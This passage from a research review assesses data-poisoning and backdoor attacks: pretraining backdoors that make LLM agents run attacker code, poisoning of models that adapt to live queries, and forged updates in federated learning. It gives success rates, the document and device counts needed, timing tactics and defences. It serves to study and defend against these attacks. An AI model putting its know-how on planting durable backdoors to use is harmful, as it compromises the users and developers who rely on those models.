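Gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model, because any random output counts as success. In pretraining, Souly and colleagues tested only gibberish and the switch to German. They tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning, where an attacker would need access to data that companies usually choose more carefully. Anthropic described the behaviours as low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

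*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of something more harmful. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models that later became agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's code. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through clean post-training that included SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

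The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try worked. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert, the figure fell to 10.5%. With the ordinary trigger and the same poisoning rate, poisoned documents written in a second style succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts.

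This is a serious result, but it took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the rare trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, or about 14 of roughly 1,000. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be about one in 2,300. The results at the lower poisoning rates also came from single runs, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower success rate, 0.8%.

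Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in 2025. A similar amount of poison therefore had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was harder and the model had gone through post-training. The experiment can't separate the effects of those two differences. It also isn't a replication of the 250-document result, because every model trained on the same amount of text and several of its authors had worked on the earlier studies.

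#### Larger models and datasets

Some current models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. In a hypothetical dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.0000028% of the text, nearly 60 times less than the lowest share tested. Because the trend was flat from 12 to 260 billion tokens, it is reasonable to expect that a simple backdoor would still need far fewer documents than a fixed share of the dataset implies, but whether it would need 250 or a few thousand is a guess.

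The agent experiments suggest that larger models may be easier to poison. With the ordinary trigger and the same 100 billion tokens, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. In the 2024 study, larger models were also more vulnerable to context extraction, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size.

#### Surviving post-training

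Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training. When they briefly trained the Pythia model that had the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero. For a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, training on 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it.

That test was rather favourable to the defender, because the training examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose examples so well. Ordinary safety training opposes compliance with harmful requests, which may be why the jailbreaking backdoor didn't survive it in 2024. It includes few examples of how to respond after a meaningless string, and the denial-of-service backdoor survived. Effects on opinions may fade too, since instruction tuning removed most of the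 shift in brand preferences caused by poisoned comments.

#### From publishing to inclusion

The researchers put their 250 documents directly into the training data, but most text on the open web is never included in training data. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 web comments of 50 tokens each in the training data to match the researchers' 420,000 tokens. At the inclusion probability of 0.13%, that would take about 6.5 million attempts.

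Anthropic makes the related point that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get any data included, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page bigger. This may overstate what the attacker could do, because much of the poison on a single page could fall into the same few batches, and the Pythia tests found that bunched poison is less efficient. One page is also much easier for a filter to remove than 250 scattered ones.

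Zhang and colleagues suggest that a perplexity filter could detect denial-of-service documents, because hundreds of random tokens look nothing like normal writing. They expect false claims and context-extraction examples in fluent English to get past most filters. Denial of service, the attack with the best evidence that a small, constant number of documents is enough, may therefore be one of the easier attacks to filter out.

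Zhang and colleagues propose that developers include harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end. A company that did this with its own filters, training schedule and post-training could measure how many documents it takes to poison a model that people use.

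## Models that keep learning from live queries

A language model usually finishes training before the public starts using it. With test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps adjusting its parameters to the inputs users send. An attacker then doesn't need to get past a crawler or a filter, because anyone who can submit a query can submit training data. But the attacker's influence depends on how many ordinary queries from other users arrive at about the same time.

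### How a model adapts without labels

Developers use test-time adaptation to help a model handle conditions that were rare in its training data. Cong and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises traffic signs in all weather. Nobody labels the foggy pictures as they come in, so the program has to learn from the pictures alone.

Adapting to live queries can greatly improve accuracy. One of their classifiers, trained on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, labelled only 19% of low-contrast pictures correctly. After adapting to 40 batches of such pictures, it got 84% right.

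Many methods change how the network normalises its internal values. Certain layers subtract an average from these values and divide by their spread. A conventional model uses the average from its training data, but an adapting model may use the average of the current batch. Suppose that in one of these layers, ordinary pictures produce values around 10 and hostile pictures around 50. A batch of 190 ordinary and 10 hostile pictures has an average of about 12. With 100 of each, the average is about 30. The network applies this average to every picture in the batch, so one user's picture can change the prediction for another's.

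Some methods also update parameters that carry over to later batches. TENT, one of the best known, adjusts them to make the model's predictions more confident. It has no labels to check against, so it can make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

### What each attacker can see

Researchers studying these systems have made very different assumptions about how much an attacker knows. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current parameters and can read every ordinary picture in the batch.

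Cong and colleagues assumed an outside attacker who knows the service's adaptation method but not the model's architecture, parameters or outputs. This attacker prepares poisoned images using a separate model trained on similar data.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier assumptions may exaggerate the danger. They propose a grey-box protocol in which the attacker has the original model, perhaps because it is public, and sees the service's predictions for their own queries. The attacker uses those predictions to keep a copy of the model roughly up to date, but never sees other users' inputs.

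| What the attacker has | Wu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parameters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Current parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Model's outputs | Yes, by calculation | No | For their own queries |
| Other users' inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Poisoning rates tested | 0.5% to 64% | 0% to 100% | 10% to 50% |

Su and colleagues describe the 2023 attack by Cong's team as "offline", meaning that all the poison arrives before any ordinary queries. This is true of the team's main experiments, but they also tested mixing the poison with ordinary pictures and sending it after them. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Su and colleagues state that all three protocols let the attacker obtain the original model, which Cong's threat model explicitly rules out. The attacker in the 2023 paper therefore knows less than the attacker in the supposedly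 more realistic protocol.

The new protocol also allows the attacker a large share of the traffic. In most of its experiments, the attacker sends half of all queries, which would be difficult and conspicuous at a busy service.

### What an insider could do

For each batch of 200 pictures, Wu and colleagues chose one ordinary picture as the target and a wrong label at random. They then designed hostile pictures to make the model give that label to the target, which they did not alter. The table shows how often this worked across six adaptation methods. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain distorted versions of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet-C has larger pictures in 1,000 categories.

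| Hostile share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 10% | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 20% | 83–93% | Almost 100% | Not reported |

The attack can also be hard to notice. In one test on CIFAR-10-C, where 20% of the pictures were hostile, the researchers tried to cause a particular mistake while keeping the other predictions accurate. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time, and accuracy on other ordinary pictures fell by only about two percentage points.

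When the attacker aimed to cause as many mistakes as possible, a 20% share raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from about 11% to 28%. On ImageNet-C, a 10% share raised it from 43–48% to 70–79% across the three methods in the main results.

These figures assume almost perfect timing. The attacker has to read the ordinary pictures in a batch, use them to calculate the hostile ones, and add those before the server processes the batch. At 200 queries a second, a batch of 200 fills in one second. Wu and colleagues concede that getting the ordinary pictures could be difficult in practice, and suggest that future attackers could substitute pictures from the internet.

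### How much damage remains with less knowledge

All three teams attacked TENT on CIFAR-10 pictures with 20% of the inputs hostile, which allows a rough comparison.

| Attacker | Rise in error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 16.5 |
| Cong and colleagues | 2.9 to 11.6, depending on the distortion |
| Su and colleagues | 7.2 or 41.8, depending on the attack |

The teams used different networks and levels of distortion, so small differences between their results mean little. But the 41.8-point rise is surprising because it comes from an attacker who sees far less than Wu's insider. One likely reason is that Wu's main attack exploits only the normalisation of the current batch, whereas Su's attack corrupts TENT's parameters, so the damage can build up across batches.

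Su's team argue from results for the older attacks that earlier work overstated the risk. When they applied their restrictions to the attack by Wu and colleagues, it raised TENT's error only from 19.7% to 26.0%, even though half the inputs came from the attacker. This was a rather harsh test of the older attack, because the restricted version relied on a fixed copy of the original model and used half of the attacker's own pictures as stand-ins for other people's.

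Another of their experiments measures more cleanly how much an attacker gains from access to the parameters. The target was EATA, a method designed to ignore uncertain inputs. Its error rate was normally 18.0%. An attacker who used only the original model raised it to 23.3%. Updating a copy of the model with the service's predictions raised it to 45.2%, and access to the live parameters raised it to 52.3%. So the attacker gained much more from seeing outputs than from then seeing the parameters as well. The copying method uses the probability the model gives to every category, so a service that returned only the most likely label would probably be harder to copy.

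#### Some methods resist much better than others

When half of the inputs were malicious, the damage depended heavily on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, the worst attack against TENT raised its error from 19.7% to 73.9%. The worst attack against ROID, a newer method that keeps blending the adapted model with the original, raised its error only from 16.4% to 19.1%.

A model that did not adapt got 43.8% of these pictures wrong. Under the worst attack, four of the seven adaptation methods still had lower error rates, between 18% and 34%. EATA did slightly worse, and TENT and a related method, RPL, did much worse. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model's error was 82.1%, and all four methods tested there stayed below 79% under every attack.

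So turning adaptation off to avoid poisoning would often reduce accuracy more than the attack would. This comparison covers only general accuracy, so it wouldn't reassure somebody whose particular picture the attacker wanted the model to get wrong.

### Where the poison falls in the stream

Cong and colleagues also tested how much the order of queries matters, since their attacker can't control it. One experiment used DUA, a method that keeps a running average of the values it uses for normalisation. They sent the model 500 poisoned and 500 ordinary pictures, then measured its accuracy on pictures blurred as if by frosted glass. Accuracy was 66.2% when the poisoned pictures came first and 44.4% when they came last.

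The way DUA updates its average explains most of this:

new average = (1 − *m*) × old average + *m* × value from the latest input

Here *m* is the weight of the latest input. After *k* more inputs, its weight is *m*(1 − *m*)^*k*. In these experiments, *m* fell from about 0.1 for the first input towards a minimum of 0.005. At the minimum, an input loses half its weight after 138 more inputs, and 500 inputs replace about 92% of the average, so whichever group comes last largely determines how the model behaves.

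The same formula suggests that a newly launched or reset model is especially exposed. The first ten inputs would make up about 55% of its average, whereas ten inputs to a model already running for a while would make up only about 5%. This may explain why ten poisoned pictures cut a new DUA model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8% in the paper's test, which included no ordinary queries.

Ordinary queries that arrive before the attack offer much less protection than those that arrive after it. The researchers also tested TTT, which trains part of the network on each input by having it guess how far a picture has been rotated. Sending 200 poisoned pictures to a new TTT model reduced its accuracy on blurred pictures by 37.7 points. The drop was still 32.8 points when the model had already adapted to 5,000 ordinary pictures, even though poison made up less than 4% of the pictures it had received.

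By contrast, the DUA model's accuracy recovered to about 66% after 500 ordinary pictures, whether it had first received 50 or 500 poisoned ones. After 20 poisoned pictures and only 100 ordinary ones, it recovered to 64.5%. Cong and colleagues accept that recovery is inevitable but argue that a temporary drop could still cause an accident.

#### Attackers who choose their positions

Theoretical work on online learning often gives the attacker more control. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) and Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020) studied attackers who decide which points in a stream to alter. According to Cong and colleagues, such attacks assume white-box access and some knowledge of the test data. Su and colleagues say that the attack by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also requires the attacker to know how the model updates.

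The running average gives a rough idea of what this control is worth. An attacker who cares about one particular moment should place the poison immediately before it, where it has the most weight. For an attacker who wants to cause as much total harm as possible, the position matters less. If harm is proportional to the shift in the average, then over the next *n* inputs, counting the poisoned one itself, a poisoned input has this much total influence:

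total influence = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

When *m* is 0.005 and *n* is 1,000, this is about 99% of the maximum. Any position works about equally well, as long as many queries follow it.

The experiments by Su and colleagues fit this fairly well. They compared poison spread evenly through the stream with the same amount concentrated in a short period, and measured error over the whole stream. In five of six comparisons of their own two attacks, concentrating the poison added 0.8 to 1.8 points to the average rise in error. In the sixth, it reduced the rise by about 1.5 points. They conclude that concentrated attacks generally work better, but the advantage is small. It might be larger at lower poisoning rates, since half of the inputs in these tests were poisoned.

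In accumulative poisoning (Pang et al., 2021), the attacker first prepares the model and then triggers the damage with a later input. An outsider could roughly follow this order by sending the trigger after their other queries. But ordinary queries in between would gradually undo the preparation, and the outsider wouldn't know how many had arrived. At 200 queries a second, the DUA average would lose half of the preparation in about 0.7 seconds. The attack looks more plausible against a method with a longer memory, or when few other people are using the service.

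### Quiet hours and dilution

Suppose an attacker sends 10 hostile queries a second. At a busy hour, ordinary users send 190 a second, so 5% of all queries are hostile. At a quiet hour, ordinary users send 10 a second, so the hostile share rises to 50%. By choosing the quiet hour, the attacker makes the poison ten times more concentrated without sending more queries or controlling the order in which they arrive.

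This difference could decide whether an attack works. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments by Wu and colleagues, a 5% share of hostile queries produced the chosen mistake about a quarter of the time, and a 32% share produced it almost every time. The attacker could also use the quiet hour to send fewer queries, since a 5% share would take about one hostile query every two seconds instead of ten a second.

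#### More mistakes per user, but fewer users

A higher error rate at a quiet hour may not cause more mistakes in total, because fewer people are using the model. Su and colleagues measured error rates on CIFAR-10-C at three poisoning rates, and we can use their results to calculate the number of extra mistakes per hostile query. There are nine ordinary queries for each hostile one when 10% of queries are hostile, but only one when 50% are.

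The table uses the stronger of their two attacks in each case. SAR is another method that tries to screen out unreliable inputs.

| Method | Hostile share | Rise in error, in points | Extra mistakes per 100 hostile queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 10% | 18.5 | 166 |
| TENT | 20% | 41.8 | 167 |
| TENT | 50% | 54.1 | 54 |
| EATA | 10% | 4.2 | 38 |
| EATA | 20% | 10.5 | 42 |
| EATA | 50% | 27.2 | 27 |
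| SAR | 10% | 1.0 | 9 |
| SAR | 20% | 2.4 | 10 |
| SAR | 50% | 7.9 | 8 |

For all three methods, going from a 20% share to a 50% share raised the error rate but reduced the number of mistakes per hostile query. An attacker who wanted to cause as many mistakes as possible would therefore do better at a moderately busy hour. A quiet hour suits an attacker who wants the service to fail badly for whoever is using it at the time. It also suits an attack on a particular person, but only if that person uses the service then, which the attacker usually can't control.

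The damage probably wouldn't last until morning either. In the DUA experiments, 500 ordinary pictures undid most of it, and a model receiving 190 queries a second would get that many in under three seconds.

An attacker could also increase the hostile share by sending queries in a burst, such as all 200 in one second instead of 10 a second for 20 seconds. Even at the busy hour, about 51% of the queries in that second would be hostile. However, a sudden spike is easy to spot, and a limit on queries per account would force the attacker to use many Sybil accounts.

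#### What the attacker must know about the service

An attacker can only use a quiet hour if they know when it is. This may be easy to guess for a service whose customers live in one time zone. A service with users worldwide may not have a quiet hour, and outsiders normally can't see how many queries other people are sending.

The attacker also benefits from knowing how the server forms batches. If it waits for 200 inputs, a batch at the quiet hour takes ten seconds to fill and contains about 100 hostile inputs. If it processes whatever has arrived each second, a batch contains about 20 inputs, of which 10 are hostile. The hostile share is the same, but an attack on a particular picture has to arrive within the same ten-second window as the picture in the first case, and the same one-second window in the second. TTT and DUA process one input at a time, so poison affects other users only through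 the changes it leaves in the model.

Large services often run several copies of a model. If the server sends each query to a random copy, the attacker's share of traffic stays about the same in all of them. But if it always sends the same user to the same copy, the attacker's queries may all reach one copy. With ten copies at the busy hour, each would receive about 19 ordinary queries a second. An attacker sending 10 queries a second to one copy would make up 34% of its traffic and leave the other nine unaffected.

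All three teams tested these conditions on standard image datasets, not on a service with real users, so it is unknown how well an outsider could exploit actual traffic patterns.

### Attacks since 2025

Recent attacks work without some of the earlier assumptions. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that doesn't require labelled pictures. It was nearly as effective as the strongest earlier attacks, and in some cases produced an error rate more than 4% higher on CIFAR-10-C. Not needing labels makes the attack easier to prepare, but I doubt it changes the overall risk much, because an attacker can usually label a modest number of their own pictures.

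*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) goes further and uses the adaptation process to create something like a backdoor in a model that is already running. The attacker needs no access to the original training data, and the attack would be harder to notice than one that makes the whole model worse.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies models that adapt on many users' devices in federated learning, where a server coordinates the participants and may choose who takes part. It tests attackers with and without access to the live parameters and other users' inputs, and treats full access as an unrealistic upper limit. The attack was weaker without this access but still worked.

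### Defences that limit what the model learns

Su and colleagues tested combinations of simple safeguards on CIFAR-10-C, with half of the inputs malicious. They started with a basic method whose error rate rose to 54.1% under one attack and 73.9% under the other.

| Safeguards | Error under first attack | Error under second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Ignore uncertain inputs | 46.2% | 35.9% |
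| Also require consistent predictions for altered copies of each picture | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also use a slowly changing average of the model's parameters | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The last combination brought the error rate close to the 19.7% that the basic method had without an attack. This is encouraging because the attacker controlled so much of the stream, but the attacks weren't designed to defeat this combination. Rifat and colleagues report that existing defences were almost ineffective against their attack, so it is too early to consider the problem solved.

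Training the original model on hostile examples also helps. Cong and colleagues found that it stopped their poison from reducing a TTT model's accuracy, but it made the model less accurate to begin with and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long. Compressing the pictures, resizing them or reducing their number of colours did not stop the attack. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, models trained on hostile examples were much harder to attack with 8 hostile pictures in a batch of 200, but attacks with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

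Another approach is to make the normalisation less sensitive to a few extreme values. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier defence, MedBN, which replaces the batch average with a median. With 190 ordinary values of 10 and 10 hostile values of 50, the average is 12 but the median is still 10. If half of the values are hostile, the median no longer reliably reflects the ordinary ones. A median-based defence could therefore work well at busy times but fail at a quiet hour, when fewer ordinary queries arrive to outnumber the hostile ones. The 2026 paper proposes its own defence against hostile inputs in a stream, which developers can add to existing adaptation methods.

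Wu and colleagues reduced the influence of each batch by blending its statistics with those from the original training data. Giving the training data 60% of the weight lowered accuracy only slightly on ImageNet-C. Combining this with a model trained on hostile examples reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% when 10% of the batch was hostile. But a model that relies more on its training data is less able to adapt if conditions change a lot.

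An operator could also control dilution directly, for example by adding 180 trusted pictures to the quiet-hour batch of 10 hostile and 10 ordinary ones, which would reduce the hostile share from 50% to 5%. The server could also stop adapting the model when too few accounts are active, though Sybil accounts could make a quiet service look busy. Both measures would make it harder for an attacker to gain an advantage by waiting for quiet hours, but neither provides a mathematical guarantee. Certified defences for online learning can provide one under stated limits on the attacker.

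## Federated learning and participants chosen by the server

A model that adapts to live queries learns from anyone who sends one, but in federated learning the server decides which devices contribute and when. An attacker who controls a device may therefore have to wait a long time before the server selects it.

Suppose a company wants its phone keyboard to suggest the next word but doesn't want to collect what people type. In each round of training, its server picks a random sample of phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own text and sends back an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model. Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri have both used this method, called federated learning, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues noted in *Back to the Drawing Board*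 (2021).

### How often the server picks a hostile device

If a fraction *f* of all devices is compromised and the server picks *n* devices at random each round, the chance that a round has no compromised device is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1 million devices, 1,000 of them compromised and 1,000 picked per round, the server picks one compromised device per round on average. But 0.999^1000 is about 0.37, so about 37% of rounds have none. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of compromised devices.

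| Compromised devices in 1 million | Average number picked per round | Rounds with none | Average wait for a round with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 100 rounds |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 10.5 rounds |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 1.6 rounds |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 | 1 round |

Averaging then dilutes the hostile updates. One update of ordinary size makes up 0.1% of an average of 1,000 updates. If the server picked only 100 devices per round, the attacker with 1,000 compromised devices would get into about one round in ten, but a hostile update would then make up 1% of the average. Picking fewer devices per round makes hostile updates less frequent but gives each one more weight, so the attacker's long-run share of influence stays the same.

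Some systems give more weight to devices that report more data. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) warns that a hostile device could exploit this by overstating the size of its dataset.

New honest users also reduce the attacker's influence. If the number of phones using the keyboard grows to 10 million and the server still samples 1,000 per round, only about one round in ten will include any of the attacker's 1,000 phones. In the 250-document experiments on language models, the researchers put every poisoned document into the training data, but in federated learning the server may never pick most of the attacker's devices.

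### Poisoned data and forged updates

An attacker can poison the examples on a device and let the genuine software train on them, or take over the software and send a forged update that no training on real data would produce. Researchers call the second attack model poisoning. It is not data poisoning in the strict sense, but studies of federated learning often compare the two.

Forged updates are much more powerful because the attacker can make them very large. If the server averages 100 updates, each one has a hundredth of the effect it would have alone. The attacker can cancel out this dilution by sending an update a hundred times the usual size.

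*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in a simulation where about 83,000 participants trained a word-prediction model and the server picked 100 of them per round. A single forged update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. Poisoned data on one device in one round did not create a backdoor.

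They also tested attackers who controlled several devices. With forged updates, 8 participants, or 0.01%, were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. To match this, data poisoning needed 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but about 2,100, or 2.5%, according to its results section, which is at least 50 times as many by either count. On an image task, forged updates from 1% of participants worked as well as poisoned data from 20%.

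#### What each costs

An attacker can poison the data on a device without breaking into its software or knowing anything about the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that such an attacker could compromise up to about 0.1% of the devices in a real system. They put the limit at about 0.01% for an attacker who forges updates, because that attacker has to defeat the security of each device's operating system.

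Shejwalkar and colleagues say an attacker could get that many devices by buying phones at about $25 each and breaking into them, renting access to a network of hijacked phones, or compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid antimalware services and checks for tampered devices, and might need skilled engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. The researchers argue that people with this much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

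At $25 each, the 100 phones needed to make up 0.01% of a million-device system would cost $2,500. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 0.01% would be 100,000 phones and would cost $2.5 million, excluding engineering. Poisoning data on 0.1% would involve a million phones. I find it hard to see how an attacker would get misleading text onto that many phones without buying them or breaking into them, so 0.1% may be too high for a system of this size.

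These estimates also assume that the service keeps out fake devices, the equivalent of Sybil accounts. An attacker who could register thousands of simulated phones would avoid most of the hardware cost.

### Waiting for a late round

The single forged update worked best when the model was close to convergence, when further training changes it little. Early in training, honest updates are large and overwrite the backdoor. Later, they mostly cancel one another out, so the backdoor tends to last longer.

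An attacker can't choose which round it joins, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge. But companies often continue training after a model has converged, which gives the attacker more chances. A hijacked phone receives a copy of the model each time the server picks it, so it could behave normally until the model looked mature enough to attack.

The backdoor also has to be in the model when the company releases a version to users. In the word-prediction tests, even a fairly poor backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds after one forged update. If every backdoor lasted exactly 20 rounds, a release would contain one whenever the server had picked a compromised device in the previous 20 rounds. In the million-device example, the chance of this is 86% with 100 compromised devices, 18% with 10, and 2% with one.

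These percentages are rough because the lifespan comes from a much smaller system, but they suggest that random selection offers little protection if one forged update can take over the model.

With norm bounding, the server shrinks any update that exceeds a set size, so an attacker can't cancel out the averaging with one very large update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this limit along with random noise, in rounds of 1,000 participants. The attack still worked for some backdoors, but only if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in the round, or 50 devices. An attacker with 1,000 of a million devices would almost never have 50 picked in the same round, and would need about 50,000 devices to average 50 per round. Stricter limits and more noise stopped these backdoors as well, but made the model much less accurate.

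### What share of devices is realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that much of the literature on federated learning assumed an unrealistically powerful attacker. Work on leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of devices were hostile, which for Google's keyboard would mean 250 million phones. Earlier studies of attacks that reduce general accuracy typically simulated 50 to 100 participants and used all of them in every round, so the attacker never had to wait for the server to choose a hostile device.

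Their own limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they had unusual knowledge of such systems but also an interest in showing that the systems were safe.

The experiments simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 devices, and the server picked 25 or 50 of them per round. The attacker tried to reduce the model's overall accuracy. The table shows results when the server averaged the updates with no defence.

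| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Forged updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust. This seems fair for data poisoning but not for forged updates, which caused losses of 9 or 10 percentage points on two of the three tasks. Elsewhere, it calls a drop of 3 to 7 points significant for a commercial service. The paper also gives conflicting results for handwritten characters. Its main analysis reports losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from forged updates.

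The simulations may also make plain averaging look safer than it is. If 0.01% of devices are hostile, a server that picks 50 devices per round for 500 rounds will receive an average of only 2.5 hostile updates, the first after about 200 rounds. The researchers used the model's highest accuracy in any round, so progress made before the first hostile update still counted. A server that picked 1,000 devices per round would receive its first hostile update after about ten rounds, and the researchers found that one forged update could stop a model from learning further.

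#### Simple defences

The evidence for norm bounding is stronger. With this defence, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most tests, even when 1% of devices were hostile. More complicated ways of combining updates did no better overall. In a run of 5,000 rounds with forged updates from 0.1% of devices, norm bounding kept the drop in accuracy below five points.

Limiting how much data each device can use for training also works well against data poisoning. A device with more mislabelled examples produces a larger and more harmful update. On the two image tasks, poisoned data had a negligible effect when up to 1% of devices were hostile, even when each of those devices held 1,000 times as much data as an ordinary one.

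In federated learning between organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all the participants usually contribute to every round, so random selection offers no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations whose users supplied some poisoned data, and found that it had a negligible effect. They did not test forged updates, arguing that an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run institution's systems throughout training. That argument is plausible for an outsider, but less reassuring about a dishonest participant.

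#### The reply about backdoors

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) replied that Shejwalkar's team had mainly studied attacks on general accuracy. A backdoor doesn't have to override what honest users teach the model about inputs without the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept part of this, citing earlier work in which mislabelled data planted a backdoor despite leading defences.

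Zhang and colleagues used norm bounding in every experiment, and their backdoors still worked. A limit that protects general accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily stop a backdoor. However, their attacker took part in many consecutive rounds, which is a much stronger assumption than it appears.

In their weakest attack, 40 of up to 22,000 updates were hostile, or about 0.2%. But the server used only ten devices per round, and one of them was hostile in each of 40 consecutive rounds, so 10% of updates were hostile while the attack lasted. If the server chose devices at random, an attacker would need to control about 26% of all devices to have at least one among the ten in 95% of rounds.

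Another experiment used 100 devices per round and included one hostile device in each of 150 rounds. An attacker would need to control about 3% of all devices to have at least one selected in 95% of rounds of that size. That share is less extreme, but it is still 30 times what Shejwalkar's team considered realistic for data poisoning and 300 times their limit for forged updates.

### How long a backdoor lasts

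When the attacker stops contributing, honest updates gradually erase the backdoor by changing parameters it may depend on. Backdoors also fade in language-model pretraining as the model trains on clean data, but in federated learning the server may not pick the attacker again in time to renew them.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make backdoors more durable by concentrating the hostile changes in parameters that honest users' updates barely alter. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it kept a success rate of at least 50% after the attacker left. The table gives the range across three groups of triggers for a word-prediction model, with ten devices per round.

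| Consecutive rounds with a hostile device | Lifespan of an ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11–18 rounds | 54–70 rounds |
| 60 | 18–63 rounds | 105–147 rounds |
| 80 | 44–124 rounds | 123–235 rounds |
| 100 | 55–159 rounds | 173–235 rounds |

After a 40-round attack, the ordinary backdoor lasted fewer than 20 rounds, while Neurotoxin's lasted more than 40. At ten rounds a day, the lifespans in the table would range from about one day to more than three weeks.

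In the experiment with 100 devices per round, Neurotoxin's backdoor also lasted longer than the ordinary one, 154 rounds compared with 56. Adding a little random noise to the updates cut one ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41.

#### Why some backdoors last longer

How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on what honest users' data contain. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by a common sentence faded faster, probably because honest users had similar sentences on their phones. Honest users' data contain fewer examples that counteract a rare trigger, and the same is true of a language model's pretraining data.

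How long a backdoor lasts can vary widely between image tasks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary backdoor lasted 116 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 279. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, they lasted 943 and 1,723 rounds. Each honest device in the CIFAR-100 test had fewer images of the kind the backdoor affected, so its updates did less to correct the mistake. On a handwritten-digit task, Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds.

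Model size may also matter. Ordinary backdoors persisted so well in GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, that Neurotoxin added little. The word-prediction model used for the table was a smaller and older design, so the short backdoor lifespans measured in it may not apply to current language models.

#### Gaps between hostile rounds

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who took part only in every second round. The ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11, and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 51, although the attacker apparently sent the same total number of hostile updates. Honest updates were already erasing the backdoor while the attacker was building it.

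Random selection would usually produce longer gaps between hostile updates. If the 150 hostile updates in the test with 100 devices per round had been spread over all 3,000 rounds, they would have been about 20 rounds apart. In the smaller test, an ordinary backdoor lasted no more than 18 rounds, even after 40 consecutive rounds of attack. A backdoor from only one small update would probably fade before the next update arrived, though none of these studies measured this directly.

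A company could also make backdoors fade on purpose by training the model for a few more rounds on devices it trusts before releasing it. This should remove many ordinary backdoors but, judging by the longest lifespans measured, can't be relied on to remove all of them.

### Recent tests with random participation

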